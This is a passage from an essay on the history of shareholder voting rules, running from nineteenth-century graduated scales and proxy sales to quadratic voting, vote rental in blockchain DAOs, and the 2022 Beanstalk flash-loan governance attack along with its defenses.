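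Legislators may have had several purposes, some of them local. When the Pacific Railroad in Missouri wanted to drop its graduated voting scale in 1871, a newspaper recalled that the scale had been a response to the large blocks of shares owned by the city and county of St Louis, which had raised fears that the railroad would become a political machine.

### Why one vote per share won

By the end of the nineteenth century, nearly every state had moved to one vote per share. Delaware made it compulsory in 1899 and two years later turned it into a default that companies could change, as they still can. Better legal protection for small investors came mainly in the twentieth century, after the scales had gone. If the scales had existed to protect those investors, they should have lasted until then.

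*Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* proposes a different cause. As companies sold shares to people who lived far away, more shareholders voted by proxy, and managers who owned little stock learned to collect those proxies and re-elect themselves. A graduated scale helped them. Suppose one investor owns 400 of a company's 1,000 shares and sixty people own ten each. On New York's turnpike scale, the investor has 88 votes, and managers can outvote the investor by collecting proxies from nine of the sixty, which carry 90 votes. With one vote per share, the managers would need proxies from 41. Managers also had the list of shareholders, so they knew better than anyone else how many votes a majority required.

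Hilt's data are consistent with this, since companies whose directors owned little stock were more likely to have graduated scales. But the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because small investors in such companies would also have wanted protection from large holders. The article cites no legislator or investor who said that one vote per share was a remedy for proxy abuse. It presents the idea as a likely contributing factor, along with the difficulty of running elections under a complicated scale and the ease of evading one.

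Cumulative voting gave small shareholders a partial substitute. Many states adopted it, starting with Illinois in its 1870 constitution. A shareholder with 100 shares in an election for five directors has 500 votes and may give them all to one candidate, so a minority can win a seat without any change in the price of a vote.

### Selling votes to shareholders on a quadratic schedule

In 2014 Posner and Weyl proposed going back to a rising price for votes. Shareholders would buy votes from the company for each decision, on a quadratic schedule, instead of getting them with their shares. The main aim was to stop a controlling shareholder from exploiting the others.

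Suppose a shareholder with 60 per cent of the shares wants to buy a factory from the company at too low a price. The sale would cost the company $10 million but bring the buyer only $9 million, because the factory is worth less in their hands. The buyer bears $6 million of the company's loss and so gains $3 million overall, while the other shareholders lose $4 million. With one vote per share, the sale passes by 60 to 40. On a quadratic schedule, price-taking voters buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, so the votes for and against are in the ratio of 3 to 4 and the sale fails.

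The refund's design could reverse this result. If the payments went into the company's treasury, the controlling shareholder would own 60 per cent of every dollar they paid in. Each vote would in effect cost them 40 per cent of its listed price, so they would buy two and a half times as many, and the sale would pass by 7.5 to 4. To prevent this, the company would need Lalley and Weyl's kind of refund, which returns none of a voter's own money.

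Price-taking is also a poor assumption when one shareholder has three-sevenths of all the value at stake, because that shareholder can see that a large purchase of votes would decide the outcome. Ober's point about voters with a common interest also applies to shareholders, who mostly want a higher share price. Charging for votes favours the overconfident among them as well as the well informed.

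The oldest objection is that buyers can split their purchases. A company often can't tell who the real buyer is, because brokers hold many shares in their own names. In 1877 the brokerage house Kuhn, Loeb & Company voted 56,000 of its clients' shares in the Erie Railroad. Investors once divided stock among friends to gain a few extra votes, and they would have the same reason to do so again.

### Renting votes

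Brokers and lenders in the 1870s also sold the votes they held for others. The president of the Erie railroad told a New York committee that lenders who held shares as security would sell a proxy for $1, $2 or $5 a share, depending on how urgently the buyer needed it. Railroad shares usually had a face value of $100. New York banned the sale of proxies in railroad companies in 1880 and in all companies in 1890.

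Blockchain organisations have revived both one vote per share and the trade in proxies. Token holders can delegate their votes to somebody else while keeping the tokens. In 2022 the data firm Chainalysis examined ten large DAOs and found that fewer than 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. However, addresses don't correspond exactly to people, since an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address and one investor may use many addresses.

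LobbyFi is a marketplace where token holders offer their delegated votes for a fee. In April 2025 a buyer paid it 5 ether, then worth about $10,000, to direct 19.3 million votes in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The votes went to a candidate for a committee overseeing the DAO's operations. The buyer paid about a twentieth of a cent per vote. The tokens behind the votes were worth about $6.5 million, or 34 cents each, roughly 650 times as much.

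The gap is so large because a token is an asset and a single vote is only a brief use of it. Borrowing $6.5 million for a week at 8 per cent a year would cost $10,000 in interest, the same as the fee. People who rent out their votes give up even less, because they keep their tokens and any rise in price, and they have little use for their own votes, like the voters in Dekel and colleagues' model.

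People usually defend one vote per token, like one vote per share, by arguing that holders bear the losses from bad decisions. Renting tokens removes this protection. If a decision lowered the token's price by 1 per cent, an owner of $6.5 million in tokens would lose $65,000, while a renter would lose nothing. Someone who stood to gain $20,000 from that decision would profit by renting the votes for $10,000 and voting for it, but would lose money by voting for it as an owner.

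In a 2021 essay, Buterin made this separation of votes from ownership a central criticism of coin voting. He also objected that it ignores people who use a project without holding its tokens. Even without renting, the defence is weak if a holder has other interests. Somebody with 1 per cent of the tokens bears $10,000 of a $1 million loss, and would gain by accepting $20,000 to vote for the proposal that causes it.

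### The Beanstalk attack

The most extreme case of borrowed votes came on 17 April 2022. Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, gave votes to people who deposited assets with it. A two-thirds majority could immediately carry out any proposal that had been public for a day. An attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets to themselves and waited a day. They took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower has to repay within the same transaction. In that transaction, they deposited the money, obtained more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans. The project lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept about $80 million.

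A holding period would have prevented this. Many DAOs now count the tokens that each address held at some moment before voting began, so tokens borrowed during the vote carry no influence. The rule works like the Bank of the United States' three-month requirement and has a similar gap. Votes bought through a market such as LobbyFi still count, because the real owner has held the tokens all along.

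Curve, an exchange for digital currencies, bases votes on how long holders commit to keeping their tokens, rather than how long they have already held them. Holders get votes only by locking up their tokens, for up to four years, and a token locked for four years carries four times as many votes as one locked for a single year. Voters therefore have to live with the results of their decisions. But they can still sell their votes. Other projects regularly pay them, through public marketplaces, to direct Curve's rewards to those projects.

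A graduated scale works less well for a DAO than it did for a bank in 1791, because it's easier to split tokens among several accounts than it was to split shares among friends. Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, instead added a second chamber alongside its token holders in 2022. Each member has one vote and can't transfer their membership. The chamber's first task was to distribute money to projects that had already proved useful. Its members' influence doesn't depend on how many tokens they own, but somebody has to decide who can join.
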